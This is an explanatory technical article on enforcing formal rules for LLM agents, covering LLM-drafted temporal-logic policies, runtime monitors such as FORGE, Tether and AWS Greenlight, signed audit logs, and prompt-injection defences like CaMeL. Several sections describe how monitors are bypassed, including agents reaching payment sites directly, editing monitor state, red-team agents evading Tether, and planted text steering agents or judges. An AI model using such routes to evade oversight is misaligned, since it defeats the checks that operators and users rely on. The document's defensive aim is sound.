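A large shop may have hundreds of such requirements spread over several documents, and few of its staff can write temporal logic. Several groups therefore have a language model draft the rules, then use other programs and people to look for mistakes. The result is a rule set, the specification in a form that a machine can enforce. (Many papers call it a policy.)

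The draft is first parsed and checked against a schema, which lists the available tools and the types of data they take. This catches rules that refer to a nonexistent tool or compare a name with a number. Both mistranslations of the refund rule pass these checks because they use the same statements as the correct version.

A solver, a program that searches for values or traces satisfying a set of formulas, can then look for contradictions. Suppose the shop's privacy notice prohibits the agent from asking for identification until it has issued a refund, which a model translates as ¬verify(c) W refund(c). Together with the original rule, this makes refunds impossible, because each event has to come after the other. But an agent that does nothing satisfies both rules, so checking whether the rules can all hold at once won't reveal the problem. The solver has to check whether they can all hold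 in a trace that contains a refund.

A program can also list the tools that no rule mentions, such as the one for gift cards, but it can't tell whether the manager left a tool out on purpose. If the rule set allows anything it doesn't forbid, the agent can use every tool the manager forgot. A rule set that forbids anything it doesn't allow blocks those tools until somebody adds a rule.

Generated test cases can expose errors of meaning. The last two rows of the table above would reveal both mistranslations if the expected answers come from the requirement rather than the formula under test. Detecting the second error also requires a case with two customers, which a generator may never produce if it puts only one customer in each conversation. When the same model drafts the rule and the cases, it may misread the requirement the same way both times.

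A solver can compare two independent drafts of the rule and produce a trace on which they disagree. If one draft requires the verified customer to be the one who gets the refund and the other doesn't, the solver might return "verify Ben, refund Ana". The manager can then decide whether that trace should be allowed, without having to read either formula. This method can't find a mistake that both drafts share.

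In the last step, a person approves the rules. He and colleagues have a model draft the rules, then go through the policy clause by clause to check that every clause about changing data that can be enforced on a trace of tool calls has at least one rule. They write any missing rules by hand. A reviewer can catch a rule that is consistent and passes its tests but isn't what the business wants, though she can also miss one.

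Translating formulas back into English makes them easier to review. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model explain each formula it writes, but the explanation may describe the intended formula rather than the one written, which would hide the error. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses fixed templates instead, so □p always becomes "always p holds", although it uses them to generate test data. Templates produce stilted English, but the wording follows the formula exactly.

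### How often the translation is right

Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-4o scored 24.8% without any examples and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the task.

In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), one file describes the possible actions, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The models had to write the second file from an English description of a small puzzle about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms or painting floor tiles. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but about 70% of all its files described a solvable problem that was the wrong one.

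Zuo and colleagues judge correctness by turning each file into a graph of objects and facts and adding any facts that the goal implies but doesn't state. A file is correct if its objects can be matched one-to-one with those in the reference so that the two graphs are identical, even if it names the blocks differently. Many errors came from models assigning types to objects, although the block and ball puzzles don't use types. The low scores therefore partly reflect a failure to follow the supplied format rather than a misunderstanding of the puzzle.

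Newer models do far better on the same puzzles. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on about 60 *Planetarium* problems and 60 harder ones in PDDL 2.1, a version with durations and numerical quantities. After each attempt, a parser, a planner and a second language model as critic checked the file, and the model could try to repair it up to twice. The ranges below cover runs with and without a worked example.

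| Model | *Planetarium*: semantically correct | PDDL 2.1: passed all checks | PDDL 2.1: matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7–41.7% | 50.0–73.3% | 0–6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2–98.3% | 96.7–98.3% | 6.7–13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 93.3–100% | 21.7–25.0% |

The repairs explain little of the improvement, since the two stronger models already got at least 93% of *Planetarium* problems semantically correct on the first attempt. Some of the improvement may come from training data that included the benchmark, which has been public since 2024. The benchmark's descriptions also closely follow the structure of the files, so they are easier to translate than a returns policy would be.

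The last column is harder to interpret because it counts only files that match the reference file exactly, apart from object names. A file that expresses the same problem in another way counts as a failure, so the true share of correct files lies somewhere between the low match rate and the high pass rate.

The critic's verdict doesn't establish whether a file is faithful to the description either. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files the critic had accepted were unfaithful, and eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. The critic in their main experiments was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

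A PDDL problem file states a goal, while the refund rule limits what may happen on the way to one. Temporal logic is closer to what the shop needs, but recent evidence on translating requirements into it is thinner. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o translated 8.3% of requirements correctly without examples and 14.7% with five. The main problem was grounding, as the model used names that didn't match the ones supplied or invented new ones. Examples raised the share of well-formed formulas from 67.4% to 78.2%, so they helped more with format than with meaning. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its score on *Planetarium* was a poor predictor of how its successors would do.

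Grounding also explains why earlier reports were much more optimistic. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that translation systems scored almost perfectly on existing benchmarks, but that those benchmarks tested only logical structure. A system could get full marks for producing "not p until q" without working out which tool call p refers to.

No program can prove that a formula matches an English sentence, because the sentence has no formal meaning to compare it with. Researchers instead compare the formula with a reference formula that someone has written, which can also be difficult. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model for the comparison when the two formulas aren't identical, partly because a faithful translation may use different names from the reference. Some published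 accuracy figures therefore depend on the accuracy of another model. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest grade for certainty, because each is based on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### An 88-rule clinical policy

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automated the drafting and part of the checking of rules for agents that read and update medical records. All three work for Sondera, which had a product based on this approach in private beta when it announced the paper (Sondera, 2026). The 88 rules came from an earlier team, Hong and colleagues, rather than from a hospital. That team wrote the rules with the help of GPT-5.2 and hand-coded 23 of them.

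Gemini 3 Pro drafted rules in Cedar, a language for specifying which requests to permit. Cedar's tools checked the syntax and the schema and looked for rules that conflicted or had no effect. Two further model calls judged whether the rules matched the policy. Mondl and colleagues call the resulting rules formally verified, but that describes only the checks by Cedar's tools. Whether the rules match the policy still depends on a model's judgement.

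They tested the rules on recorded agent runs. In the adversarial set, which used prompts designed to provoke violations, 99 runs contained an attempt to write to a patient's record, and the rules blocked all 99. These runs came from the same set of about 50 tasks under three versions of the tools. On ordinary tasks, the rules also blocked 253 of the 259 runs that contained a write. A single rule forbidding every write would have blocked all the runs in both groups, so the results don't show that the rules block unsafe writes while allowing safe ones.

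Most of these blocks may still be correct under the policy, which requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any write. The recorded agents had rarely done so. In live use, an agent could respond to a block by asking for confirmation, which is impossible in a recording. Mondl and colleagues set out to measure how much of the policy their rules cover, and did not establish how much useful work an agent could do under them.

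Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so their rules can't express an order such as "check allergies before prescribing" in Cedar alone. Instead, ordinary code searches the user's messages for words such as "reviewed", "verified" or "none", treats a match as confirmation that the check was done, and passes a flag to Cedar. A message that uses one of these words about something else might also set the flag, and Cedar could then allow the prescription without an allergy check even if its rule is correct.

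The flag for confirming a write isn't tied to a particular patient either. A separate rule limits each session to one patient, so a confirmation for one patient can't allow a write for another. If the shop copied the flag but not the one-patient rule, it would repeat the mistranslation that lets Ben's identity check allow Ana's refund.

### Requirements that resist a formula

Mondl and colleagues left out parts of the policy that they thought no rule about tool calls could capture, including how the agent presents itself and reasons about clinical questions. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules. A shop's instructions contain similar material. "Act in the user's interest" depends on what a customer wants and can afford, and the trace may record neither. Checking "Do no harm" requires a list of harms and a way to predict them, and either decision in a refund dispute may leave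 somebody worse off. For much more powerful systems, predicting harm is itself a research problem. "Use judgement" is meant for cases that the rules didn't foresee, so writing a rule for each case defeats its purpose.

An engineer can approximate a vague requirement with a precise one. The clinical policy requires agents to retrieve only the data they need, and the Cedar version forbids requests for more than 50 records. An agent can't get past that limit by arguing, and anyone can check whether it held. But the rule lets an agent fetch 50 irrelevant records and blocks an agent that needs 51. Stricter approximations stop more bad actions but also more good ones. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers who find the rules too restrictive may switch them off entirely.

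A model judge can consider the whole conversation and react to cases that nobody listed. Sondera combines the two approaches by having models assess what an agent is doing and fixed rules decide what it may do. In the shop, a rule could forbid a refund until a judge has labelled the claim plausible. The guarantee then covers whether the judge gave this label, but not whether the label was right. The judge also reads text that a fraudster wrote, so the fraudster may be able to influence the judge in the same way as he could influence the agent.

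Developers can also rely on training a model to follow written principles, as in the Constitutional AI method. Dantas and colleagues object that the principles may conflict and that nobody can prove a model complies with any of them.

The manager could instead decide the difficult cases herself. "No refund above £100 before she approves it" has the same form as the identity rule:

for every refund r above £100: ¬send(r) W approve(r).

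A machine can guarantee the order of these two events, but it can't guarantee that she thinks about the claim. The threshold has to be high enough to avoid approval fatigue, so that she can give each request some attention.

These options work best in combination, because most vague requirements contain some precise ones. "Do no harm" includes never refunding a stranger and never emailing one customer's address to another, and both can be written as rules over the trace. A judge can screen the remaining cases and send the doubtful ones to the manager. For "use judgement", formal rules are more useful as limits on the agent's discretion than as a substitute for it. The shop could let the agent decide whether to accept a late return while still enforcing the refund cap and the identity rule.

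## Blocking rule-breaking actions as the agent runs

An approved rule set has no effect until a program, called a monitor, enforces it. The monitor sits between the model and its tools and checks each proposed call before the harness carries it out. The refund cap is a very small monitor that keeps one running total and compares two numbers. A monitor for a whole shop must remember more but works the same way.

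### The monitor's algorithm

Each time the model proposes a tool call, the monitor

1. intercepts the call before it has any effect,
2. updates its stored state with the results of earlier calls,
3. evaluates the rules against that state and the proposed call, and
4. allows the call, blocks it, or escalates it to a person.

Only allowed calls become part of the state. When a call is blocked, the agent normally receives the reason so that it can try something else.

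Rules may conflict over a call. One might allow any refund under £20 while another forbids refunds on opened headphones. In FORGE and Tether, two monitors from 2026, a prohibition overrides any permission, so the agent can't refund an opened £15 pair. If no rule covers a call, both monitors apply a default chosen by whoever wrote the rules.

When several agents act at once, the monitor has to check and record one refund before it checks the next, or it may check both against the same outdated total. FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), also waits until its record includes every event that could have influenced the call it is checking.

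### The refund rule over five calls

The identity rule from the shop's rule set, ¬refund(c) W verify(c), allows a refund to customer c only after c has passed an identity check. To enforce it, the monitor stores V, the set of customers who have passed. The proof below also uses F, the set of customers who have received a refund. Both sets start empty.

| Proposed call | Verdict | V afterwards | F afterwards |
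|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check Ben's identity (he passes) | Allowed | {Ben} | {} |
| 2. Look up Ana's order | Allowed | {Ben} | {} |
| 3. Refund Ana £40 | **Blocked**, since Ana isn't in V | {Ben} | {} |
| 4. Check Ana's identity (she passes) | Allowed | {Ben, Ana} | {} |
| 5. Refund Ana £40 | Allowed | {Ben, Ana} | {Ana} |

The block didn't end the conversation. The agent learned that Ana needed a check, ran one, and made the same refund two calls later.

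The invariant is F ⊆ V, meaning everyone who has received a refund has passed a check. It holds at the start because both sets are empty. If it holds before a call, it also holds afterwards, because a passed check only adds to V, an allowed refund only adds someone already in V to F, and every other call changes neither set. By induction, it holds after every call of every trace.

Like the proof for the refund cap, this one assumes nothing about the model, but it does assume that V never shrinks. If the manager wants identity checks to expire at midnight and the monitor empties V then, Ana is still in F but no longer in V. The invariant fails even though nobody has received an improper refund. The engineer would have to restate the invariant for a single day and empty F at midnight too.

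### When the guarantee holds

The proof concerns the monitor's own record. That record matches what happens to the shop's money only if the monitor meets the conditions for a "reference monitor", which James Anderson set out for the US Air Force in 1972 and security engineers have used since.

Every relevant action must pass through the monitor. If the agent also has a web browser and can log in to the payment provider's site, it can send a refund that the monitor never checks. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE covers only the routes they have instrumented, so code that opens its own network connection falls outside the guarantee. One remedy is to withhold the payment credential from the agent. FORGE can attach a credential to a web request after approving it, so a request that bypasses the monitor has no credential and fails.

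The agent must also be unable to change the monitor, its rules or its stored state. An agent that can edit files on the machine where the monitor runs could add Ana to V without checking her identity. The pause setting was kept out of the agent's reach for the same reason.

The monitor must also be correct. A short program is easier to examine than a long one, but real monitors depend on much more than their rules. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lists what its proofs assume to be correct, including the operating system's kernel, the program that traces the agent's commands, the network proxy and the compiler.

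Finally, the information that reaches the monitor must be true. If the identity service reports that Ana passed when she didn't, the monitor adds her to V and allows the refund. Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for their guarantee: this one, and that every action pass through the monitor.

### What blocking can and can't enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches one run and can only stop it can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, once the shop has refunded Ana without a check, nothing that happens later makes the run acceptable. The monitor can therefore wait until a call would complete such a beginning, and block that call.

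A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund. A monitor can never detect a violation of this property, because any finite trace without the refund could still continue with one. Blocking calls also can't make an agent issue a refund. This is another reason to write the identity rule with W instead of U, since U would require every customer to eventually pass a check, and no monitor can ensure that.

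The deadline makes "Every valid claim gets a refund within three days" a safety property, because a violation is final once the three days have passed. But a monitor can't prevent the violation by blocking an action, since it happens when time runs out without a refund. The monitor could alert the manager on the second day or issue the refund itself, though issuing refunds would require more power than blocking.

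Some requirements, called hyperproperties, compare several traces. For example, if the shop promises the same offer to customers with the same complaint, whatever their surname, no single conversation can show a violation. Sistla and colleagues list hyperproperties as another limit on what Tether can guarantee precisely.

### Rules about one call

In 2025, AgentSpec and Progent gave developers languages for writing such rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical rules of such systems, which deny a payment above some amount, limit the agent to a list of tools for the task, or require the user's confirmation before a deletion. Each rule depends on the proposed call and perhaps a flag set earlier in the session.

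Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a similar commercial product, AgentCore Policy, the same year and illustrated it with a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000. Such a rule uses no memory of earlier actions, so it cannot enforce the identity rule or the refund cap. For example, a $1,500 refund would get past it if split into two payments of $750.

A developer can often add the missing memory in ordinary code, as the clinical rules in Cedar did with flags. Kekatos and colleagues object that every team then writes its own version of that code, which others find hard to audit or reuse. AWS addressed this in August 2026 with Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

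### FORGE: rules about where an action came from

Sometimes a check has to consider which earlier events fed into an action, not just which events came before it. Suppose the shop runs one agent that talks to customers, one that assesses claims and one that sends refunds. The manager's approval of Ben's claim comes before the refund to Ana in the log, but had nothing to do with it.

FORGE records this as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and a link from one event to a later one means that the earlier event may have influenced the later one. The rules are in Datalog, an old language for querying databases, which can follow links through any number of steps. In words, the definition it needs is:

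- x comes from y if x depends directly on y.
- x comes from z if x depends directly on some y, and y comes from z.

Such rules are called recursive because the definition refers to itself. A rule can then require every refund above £100 to trace back to the manager's approval, whether one agent or six handled the claim in between. Datalog evaluation always finishes when the record of facts is finite, so the monitor will reach a verdict.

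FORGE has no access to the model's internals, so it treats each message the model writes as depending on everything in the conversation the model received. Palumbo and colleagues call the extra links this creates conservative, because they can only make the monitor block more. That is true for a rule against acting on suspicious text, but for a rule that requires an approval, extra links can make the monitor block less. If the approval for Ben is anywhere in the conversation, the refund to Ana counts as coming from it. The rule must therefore also require the approval to name the same customer and amount as the refund.

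They tested FORGE in several settings, with these results.

| Test | Rule-breaking, without → with FORGE | Tasks completed, without → with | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (office and banking tasks) | 14.1% → 0.9% of attacks succeed | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 s → 7.7 s |
| τ²-Bench, airline | No attacks in this test | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 s → 70.7 s |
| τ²-Bench, retail | No attacks in this test | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 s → 63.6 s |
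| MALADE (drug safety questions) | 40 → 0 unauthorised lookups | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 s → 67.3 s |

AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in tool results. The agent was GPT-4o, and in both conditions the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a mild defence. The benchmark counts most of the remaining attacks as successful because the agent tried the attacker's calls, even though FORGE blocked them. Without those, the attack success rate is 0.2%, and the attacks that are left involve the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check.

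Using FORGE meant losing about a fifth of the ordinary tasks. A much simpler defence in the same experiment, in which a model reads the user's request and picks which tools the agent may use, let 3.1% of attacks through but kept task completion at 73.4%. Whether FORGE is worth the further 11-point loss in task completion depends on how much an attack costs, and it may not be for a shop that loses £40 at a time.

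τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, is closer to the shop's work, and there the monitor raised the success rate. Agents had the airline's policy in their prompts in both conditions. With FORGE, an agent that was about to break the policy got an explanation and another chance. In the 33 combinations of airline task and model where FORGE blocked anything, success rose by 31.1 points, while differences in the other 117 were down to chance. The benefit was uneven. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 77.5% on airline tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 82.5% to 81.0%, and the share of tasks it completed on all four attempts fell from 76% to 68%.

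With 32 agents running at once, FORGE took a median of just 0.72 milliseconds to check an action, measured from the agent's side. Much of the added delay comes from what agents do after a block. In MALADE, a system of five cooperating agents, each new session had to get its own approval before reading drug labels. The agents repeatedly skipped this step, so FORGE blocked 40 lookups, and each time the agent had to request approval and try again.

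### Tether: proofs about the rule set

FORGE guarantees that a call never runs if the rules forbid it, but it doesn't prove that the rules together achieve what their author wanted over a long run. Tether, which Sistla and colleagues developed mainly at Google DeepMind, adds such proofs and also handles agents that can run any command on a computer.

If a coding agent proposes to run a script called report.py, the name doesn't show whether the script will email the customer list to a stranger. Tether runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests. It traces the requests that the program makes to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the rules allow all of them, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards the copy.

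In the researchers' example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because its state marks the report as sensitive after the copy.

The author of a rule set can then ask whether some bad state is ever reachable. If Π is the rule set, S₀ the starting state, and exec_Π(S₀, τ) the state after trace τ under those rules, the claim is

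for every trace τ: exec_Π(S₀, τ) is not bad.

This has the same form as the claim that F ⊆ V always holds, and the proof is also by induction on the trace. But Tether's test rule set has 24 rules plus lists of exceptions, and checking every case by hand would be tedious, so a language model writes the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program can check each step. The model can be unreliable because Lean rejects faulty proofs. If the claim is false, the model looks for a trace that reaches the bad state, and Lean confirms that the trace reaches it.

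Sistla and colleagues proved seven such claims, including that secret data never enters the agent's context and that an agent can't gain administrator rights after it has read sensitive or untrusted data. They also proved facts about the language itself, for example that adding a permissive rule never cancels an existing prohibition. So when several people edit a shop's rules, a careless new permission can't undo the identity rule.

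#### How Tether performed

The proofs cover the 11 kinds of action, but not the translation of real commands into them. If Tether misses one of the many ways to copy a file, its state is wrong and so is its verdict. The researchers tested for such gaps with randomly generated scripts and with an agent told to get past the monitor on ten tasks. They fixed what they found, including a failure to follow hard links, which give one file two names. Over three versions, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0%, though ten tasks is a small test.

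They also replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, and compared Tether with the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: ordinary runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | LinuxArena: ordinary runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
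| Auto mode, given Tether's rules | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

The classifier missed attacks inside scripts because its input included only the command that started each script. On LinuxArena, though, the classifier with Tether's rules missed two of 145 attacks and disturbed fewer ordinary runs than Tether did.

Tether's 100% figure is based on 344 attacks. If these were independent samples, the 3/n rule would support a miss rate below about 0.9%, but they weren't. The researchers refined the rules on runs from the benchmarks until the rules no longer blocked too much ordinary work, so the results are probably too favorable, especially for ordinary runs. They also counted only runs in which Tether could model every action. They judged that no formal monitor could handle 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because the harm in those runs lies in the meaning of what the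 agent writes. For example, an agent can insert a subtle flaw into a file it is allowed to edit without breaking any rule about files.

As with the clinical rules, the experiments used recorded runs, so they can't show how an agent would have responded to a block. Tracing also slowed the experiments considerably, and the researchers suggest a faster tracer for real use.

When attacks are rare, most of a monitor's blocks can be false alarms even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack, and the monitor blocks every attack and 5% of ordinary runs. Out of 10,000 runs, it blocks 10 attacks and about 500 ordinary runs, so 98% of its blocks are false alarms. However, blocking an ordinary run isn't always a mistake. Of the 74 ordinary runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved editing a protected file when the task didn't call for it. Another 17 involved actions like searching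 every file on the machine, which Tether has to treat as reading the secret ones. Sistla and colleagues suggest that some blocks could become questions to the user, but this brings back the problem of approval fatigue.

### When the trace leaves things out

Checking a rule about an agent's earlier actions requires a record of them. Kekatos and colleagues tested this with recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which every tool call before the last looks harmless. They wrote five general rules in a temporal logic that can also refer to data and time limits. Each rule requires approval before a type of risky action, such as a deletion, a payment or sending data outside.

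The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's 123 ordinary runs, a sample small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Three independently developed monitoring programs, one with a core that its developers had formally verified, gave the same verdicts on STAC, so faulty monitors don't explain the false alarms.

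This is because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" flags every payment. A list of forbidden words would have done as well. The effect is clearest in the banking tasks, where the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs, because both consist largely of payments. The same thing would happen in the shop if the identity rule were run on a log that left out identity checks.

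Some of the remaining failures were errors in grounding, the step that sorts calls into types. The program that did this looked for "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, and found it in the names of tools for Slack, the messaging service. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Rules did better when the recordings held more context, such as the source of a payment's recipient. But an attacker can also add text to the recording. Suppose the shop's rule allows a refund only to an account number that appears earlier in the conversation. A fraudster can satisfy it by mentioning his own account number in a message. In the study, one planted line defeated a naive check of this kind on 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the number to come from the right lookup stopped this attack without losing detections or flagging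 more ordinary runs.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record 12 fields for every call so others can properly test rules about a run's history. Their study also used recorded runs, so the 29.3% is the share of ordinary runs that a monitor would have interrupted, not the share of tasks that would have failed.

### AWS Greenlight

AWS chief executive Matt Garman said at re:Invent that customers often tell the company a lack of trust keeps their agents out of production (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). He was introducing AWS Greenlight, a service that combines rule drafting, mathematical checks on the rules and a monitor. It was available only as a preview in December 2026.

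Greenlight denies an agent access to every tool and network destination until the customer allows it, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then checks for contradictions and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach, and shows which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked. Once someone approves the rules, Greenlight enforces them outside the agent's harness, either at AgentCore's gateway, which sits between agents and their tools, or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox.

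A shop could use the preview of blocked calls to catch a rule that is too strict, but the preview wouldn't reveal a rule that is too loose unless the logs included the kind of fraud that rule allows.

AWS's announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, says that organisations need to trust that an agent "will behave as intended every time", and that Greenlight's accuracy means agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". AWS's Shawn Bice made a narrower claim in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. If Greenlight finds no way to break a rule, he regards that as mathematical proof that the agent stays within its defined limits. But the proof applies only to the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. Bice also called Greenlight just one tool in a set.

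Both statements can be true of the same product, but behaving as intended includes everything the manager wants, while the proof covers only what she wrote down. For example, Bice offered "never leave a passenger stranded" as a rule for an airline's agent. A monitor can enforce part of this by blocking any cancellation that doesn't come with a new booking. It can't find a seat for a passenger whose flight was cancelled because of weather, so that part of the requirement depends on how well the agent works.

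AWS says AgentCore's enforcement applies to all tool traffic that goes through the gateway, so customers have to make sure nothing bypasses it. Sistla and colleagues couldn't compare Tether with Strands Box running Dogwood because the sandbox supports only its own restricted shell, not arbitrary programs. They also considered Dogwood's rules too limited for general commands, though they were promoting a rival design. A narrow sandbox makes guarantees easier but is less useful to a coding agent. The restrictions probably wouldn't affect a refund agent.

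The customers Help Net Security names, including Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics, mostly described plans. Figures on attacks stopped or tasks completed would show how the service performs in practice.

### Showing an outsider that the monitor ran

The shop's insurer may accept the proof that F ⊆ V and still doubt that the monitor was switched on last Tuesday. The shop can address part of that doubt with a signed log.

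For every call, the monitor writes an entry eᵢ with the call, the verdict and the time. It then calculates

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The monitor signs each hᵢ with a private key. Each fingerprint includes the one before, so if somebody alters entry 40, every fingerprint from the 40th onwards is wrong. The insurer can recalculate them all and apply the rules again to each entry, without trusting the shop's summary.

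Whoever holds the key could still rewrite the whole log and sign it again. To prevent this, the monitor can send its latest fingerprint to the insurer every hour. The shop could then falsify only the entries made since the last fingerprint, which cover at most an hour.

The log also omits any action that bypassed the monitor. An auditor can check refunds against the payment provider's records. If the log lists 18 refunds on Tuesday and the provider lists 19, one bypassed the monitor. Actions such as reading a customer's address leave no independent record to check against.

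A signature shows that the log's writer had the key, but the writer could be a program with the rules removed. Hardware attestation addresses this. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or change. When the monitor starts there, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the monitor's code and rule set. The monitor creates its signing key inside the protected area, and the chip uses a secret built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement linking the fingerprint to that key. The insurer sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the statement, so that the shop can't present an old one. He then compares the fingerprint with that of the version he examined.

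If everything matches, he knows that this exact program, with these exact rules, held the key that signed the log. The program could still have bugs, or the rules could fail to express what the manager meant, because the chip doesn't check for either problem. The monitor may also have received false information, such as a report of an identity check that never took place. And he has to trust the chip and its maker. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors, which would have let an attacker forge attestations.

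Attestation is more informative if the shop also keeps the agent's only payment credential inside the protected area. Any refund made with that credential must then have come from the monitor, so the insurer has evidence that it was checked against the rules. Staff could still issue a refund by hand with a different credential, and that refund would appear only in the payment provider's list.

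## Keeping untrusted data from choosing the agent's actions

A monitor can allow a call that nobody at the shop wanted. The rules let the agent email sales reports because the manager often asks for them. If the agent emails one because of a sentence on a supplier's web page, the call may differ from a legitimate one only in its origin. FORGE can trace origins, but it links each call to the whole conversation, so one untrusted page makes every later call suspect.

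In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction comes in text that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a file. A stranger without access to the shop's systems can use it to steer the agent, which acts with the manager's permissions.

Developers can train models to ignore such text, or they can filter it out, but neither method has a known failure rate against attackers who adapt. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite a study in which attacks got past a combination of two such defences every time and bypassed 12 others about as easily.

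*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes another approach, which is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. That privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools. A separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

### CaMeL

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a system called CaMeL. Suppose the manager types "send the report to the address in Bob's note". The privileged model receives her request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Slightly simplified, it might be:

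```
note    = read_file("Bob's note")
address = extract("the email address", note)
report  = read_file("Sales report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An ordinary program, the interpreter, then runs these lines in order. It reads the note and stores the text in a variable without showing it to the privileged model. For the second line, it gives the note to the quarantined model, which returns an address. Misleading text in the note could make that address wrong, but it couldn't add a fifth line.

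The interpreter also labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.

| Value | Source | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file names | The manager's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| note | A file that Bob wrote | Untrusted | Manager, Bob |
| address | The note, through the quarantined model | Untrusted | Manager, Bob |
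| report | The shop's accounts | Trusted | Manager, Bob, Dana |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the shop's policy. For example, the policy might allow an email only if every recipient may read everything attached to it. If the address belongs to Dana, the accountant, the interpreter sends the report. If it belongs to a stranger, the interpreter can block the call or ask the manager to confirm it, as TechSpot describes.

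A stricter policy could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. The interpreter would then stop even the email to Dana, because her address came from Bob's note.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection of the program, meaning that the agent's tool calls follow a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may select among any branches in the plan, but it can't create a new one. The policy check at each call is a separate protection. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL with temporal logic, notes that separating the models may not stop an attacker from changing the data in a correctly chosen call.

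### How labels combine

The labels come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. Let T mean trusted and U untrusted, and let L mean public and H secret. The orderings

T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H

mean that data may move from left to right but not back. A trusted price may appear in an untrusted document, for example, but untrusted text can't serve as a trusted instruction.

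When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result's label is the join (⊔) of their labels, the lowest label at or above both. So T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. If the agent summarizes its own trusted price list and an untrusted customer review together, the summary is untrusted.

With sets of permitted readers, the join is the intersection. If the manager had asked the agent to paste Bob's note into the report, the combined document's readers would be

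{manager, Bob, Dana} ∩ {manager, Bob} = {manager, Bob},

and the interpreter would no longer send it to Dana.

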